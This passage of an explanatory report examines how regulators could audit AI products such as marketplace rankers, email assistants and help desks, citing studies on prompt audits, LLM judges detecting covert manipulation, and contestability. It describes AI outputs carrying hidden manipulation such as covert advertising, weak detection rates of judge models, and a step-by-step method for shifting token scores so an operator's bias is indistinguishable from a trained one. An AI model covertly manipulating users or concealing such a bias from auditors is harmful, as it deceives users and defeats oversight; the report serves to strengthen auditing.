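AISPA would need changes before it could audit a ranker. It leaves out the core instructions that a product needs in order to work. "Score each lamp by match and margin" arguably defines what the ranker does, so an auditor might skip the sentence that matters to sellers. The audit also covers users, and a seller or an email recipient may not be one. It would also find nothing if the operator added thirty points to the house brand in ordinary code.

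A prompt also doesn't reliably show how a product behaves. *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) reviews 287 papers and finds conflicting claims about what system prompts can achieve. It warns that regulators may control the text of a prompt without controlling the product's behaviour. In the flight-booking experiments, for example, an instruction to put the customer first backfired with two models. Operators can also rewrite a prompt the day after an audit.

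### Looking for hidden intentions

An auditor who cannot see the prompt can still examine the outputs. In *Unknown Unknowns*, Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) tested how well language models detect "hidden intentions" such as covert advertising, political slant, false authority and emotional pressure. Two small models replied to 4,000 prompts across ten categories, with an obvious manipulation in half of the replies. Stronger models then judged which replies were manipulative.

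The judges did fairly well when they were given a description of the manipulation. GPT-4.1 caught 88% of the manipulated replies and wrongly flagged 10% of the others. Without the description, the judges did worse. OpenAI's o3 missed 52% of the manipulated replies, while Claude Opus 4 missed only 2% but flagged 66% of the harmless ones. The newer GPT-5.4 raised fewer false alarms than GPT-4.1 but missed more manipulation.

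Half the replies in the test were manipulative, surely a much higher share than in most products. If only one reply in a thousand were manipulative, then out of 100,000 replies GPT-4.1 would correctly flag 88 of the 100 manipulative ones and wrongly flag 9,990 others, even when told what to look for. An auditor would have to read, on average, more than a hundred flagged replies to find each real case. Srivastav and colleagues conclude that regulators can't yet reliably enforce a ban on manipulative AI this way.

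A model's bias is easier to audit when it comes from a standing preference set by the operator. The preference affects many outputs, so an auditor can compare averages without judging any single reply. Camargo suggests asking a model to compare brand A with brand B, then brand B with brand A, many times, to see whether it favours one regardless of order. A marketplace auditor could similarly submit listings that are identical except for the brand. Such a test could find a preference of a few points that no reader would notice in one list.

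Outsiders often can't test a site's model with hundreds of false listings, since submitting them may break the site's rules. The EU's Digital Services Act helps by requiring the largest platforms to pay for an independent audit every year and share data with approved researchers who study wider risks to society. A help desk's queue is harder to study because an outsider sending test messages would need many accounts, including some that the company considers valuable.

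### Why outputs can't show where a bias comes from

Suppose an audit finds that an email program suggests its maker's file-sharing service unusually often. The preference could come from the model's training or from a layer the operator adds while the model runs. Camargo proves that an auditor can't tell which from the outputs alone.

The proof starts from how a language model chooses a word. It gives each possible next word a score, and software turns the scores into probabilities. The operator can change the scores first. In plain steps:

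1. Take a model that gives each possible word *w* a probability P(*w*).
2. Choose the probabilities Q(*w*) that you would like people to see. Any will do, as long as you use only words to which the model already gives some chance.
3. Add log(Q(*w*) / P(*w*)) to the score of each word. This multiplies its probability by Q(*w*) / P(*w*), and P(*w*) × Q(*w*) / P(*w*) = Q(*w*). The altered system now produces exactly the probabilities you chose.
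4. Imagine another model that training has taught to produce Q(*w*) by itself, with nothing added.
5. Both systems give every word the same probability in every test, so no number of tests can distinguish them.

In the earlier file-sharing example, the rival's service was twice as likely as the operator's. The operator could swap the two probabilities by subtracting about 0.69 from the rival's score and adding the same amount to its own. A model that had learned to prefer the operator's service could produce the same suggestions without any adjustment to the scores.

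The proof limits what an auditor can say about the cause of a bias, but the auditor can still detect the bias. It also assumes that the auditor has only the outputs. An auditor who can run an unaltered copy of the model or inspect the operator's code can often find the cause. Camargo doesn't claim that any major company secretly alters outputs in this way.

Tests of the model alone have the opposite weakness. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, give the example of two medical products built on the same model. One answers questions about drug interactions straight away, and the other first asks about the patient's history and allergies. Testing the model wouldn't reveal this difference. An operator therefore can't use the model maker's test results to show that its ranking is fair.

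The source of a bias matters most to whoever has to fix it or pay for it. A shopper or seller needs to know only that the product is biased, so a law that holds the operator responsible for the whole product can be enforced before anyone investigates which part caused the bias. The operator can then raise the problem with the model's maker.

Camargo suggests attestation as a technical remedy. Secure hardware signs a record of which model, settings and other software produced the outputs, so an auditor can check that the approved version is still running. In the marketplace, that record would also have to cover the code that adds thirty points to the house brand. Attestation can show that the approved ranking ran, but somebody still has to judge whether it is fair.

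### Confidentiality and who checks

Operators have a good case against publishing everything, because outsiders could copy, attack or exploit the published material. Neumann and colleagues report that secrecy also makes a model's safety rules harder to get around.

None of this justifies hiding a prompt or a ranking formula from an auditor. Lin and colleagues propose that operators submit their system prompts to independent auditors before launch, and that the public learn only whether a product has passed. European law already has a similar compromise for explanations. In a 2025 case about a refused mobile phone contract, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a company that considers the explanation a trade secret must give it to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person affected may see.

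Confidential audits only work if companies can't easily avoid them. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), a study of New York City's hiring law, checked 391 employers and found only 18 published bias audits and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers may not have broken the law, because it covers only software that largely replaces human judgment, and employers decide whether theirs does. Outsiders couldn't tell which employers were exempt. A better law would require companies to say publicly when they claim an exemption.

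### How people can object

Shi and DiFranzo reviewed 63 documents about AI agents. Thirty clearly showed effects on people other than the user, but these documents rarely described a way for those people to find out or object. Only one document included a clear way to contest an action, and it was a general paper on designing contestable AI, not a description of a working agent. Another 28 described a partial way, such as feedback without a promise of review. One researcher did most of the classification, and no second person checked it.

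Shi and DiFranzo suggest that an affected outsider may need only a short record of what happened, on whose authority, which organisation is responsible and how to correct it. The record should carry a reference number that links a complaint to the operator's logs. This would not reveal the prompt or other people's data.

Even people who know how to object often don't. According to KFF, a health policy research group, patients and doctors appealed only 11.7% of the requests that Medicare Advantage insurers refused in 2023, but 81.7% of those appeals succeeded at least in part. People probably appeal when they have a strong case, so most of the other refusals may have been correct. Still, an operator shouldn't take few complaints as evidence that its model works well.

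The email recipient may have nothing to appeal, because the program has made no decision about them and the writer can explain or correct the message. A recipient who was notified that a model suggested some of the words would still learn little about whether the writer meant them. Checking the tool before anyone uses it is more likely to help.

The seller needs a way to correct facts more than a way to dispute a score. If the marketplace has wrongly marked the shop as a reseller, a page showing the shop's recorded details would let the seller find and report the mistake. Reviewing every complaint about a low rank would be much more expensive, since nearly every seller would like to rank higher.

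At the help desk, the automatic reply could name the team that has the ticket and include a button for "wrong team or urgent". Some customers would press it just to get a faster answer. In the earlier example, the model missed 20 urgent requests out of 10,000. Suppose 15 of those 20 customers press the button, along with 300 others whose requests aren't urgent. Skimming all 315 messages at a minute each would take staff about five and a quarter hours, roughly the time they need to answer 32 requests. They would find 15 urgent requests that would otherwise have stayed in the ordinary queue.
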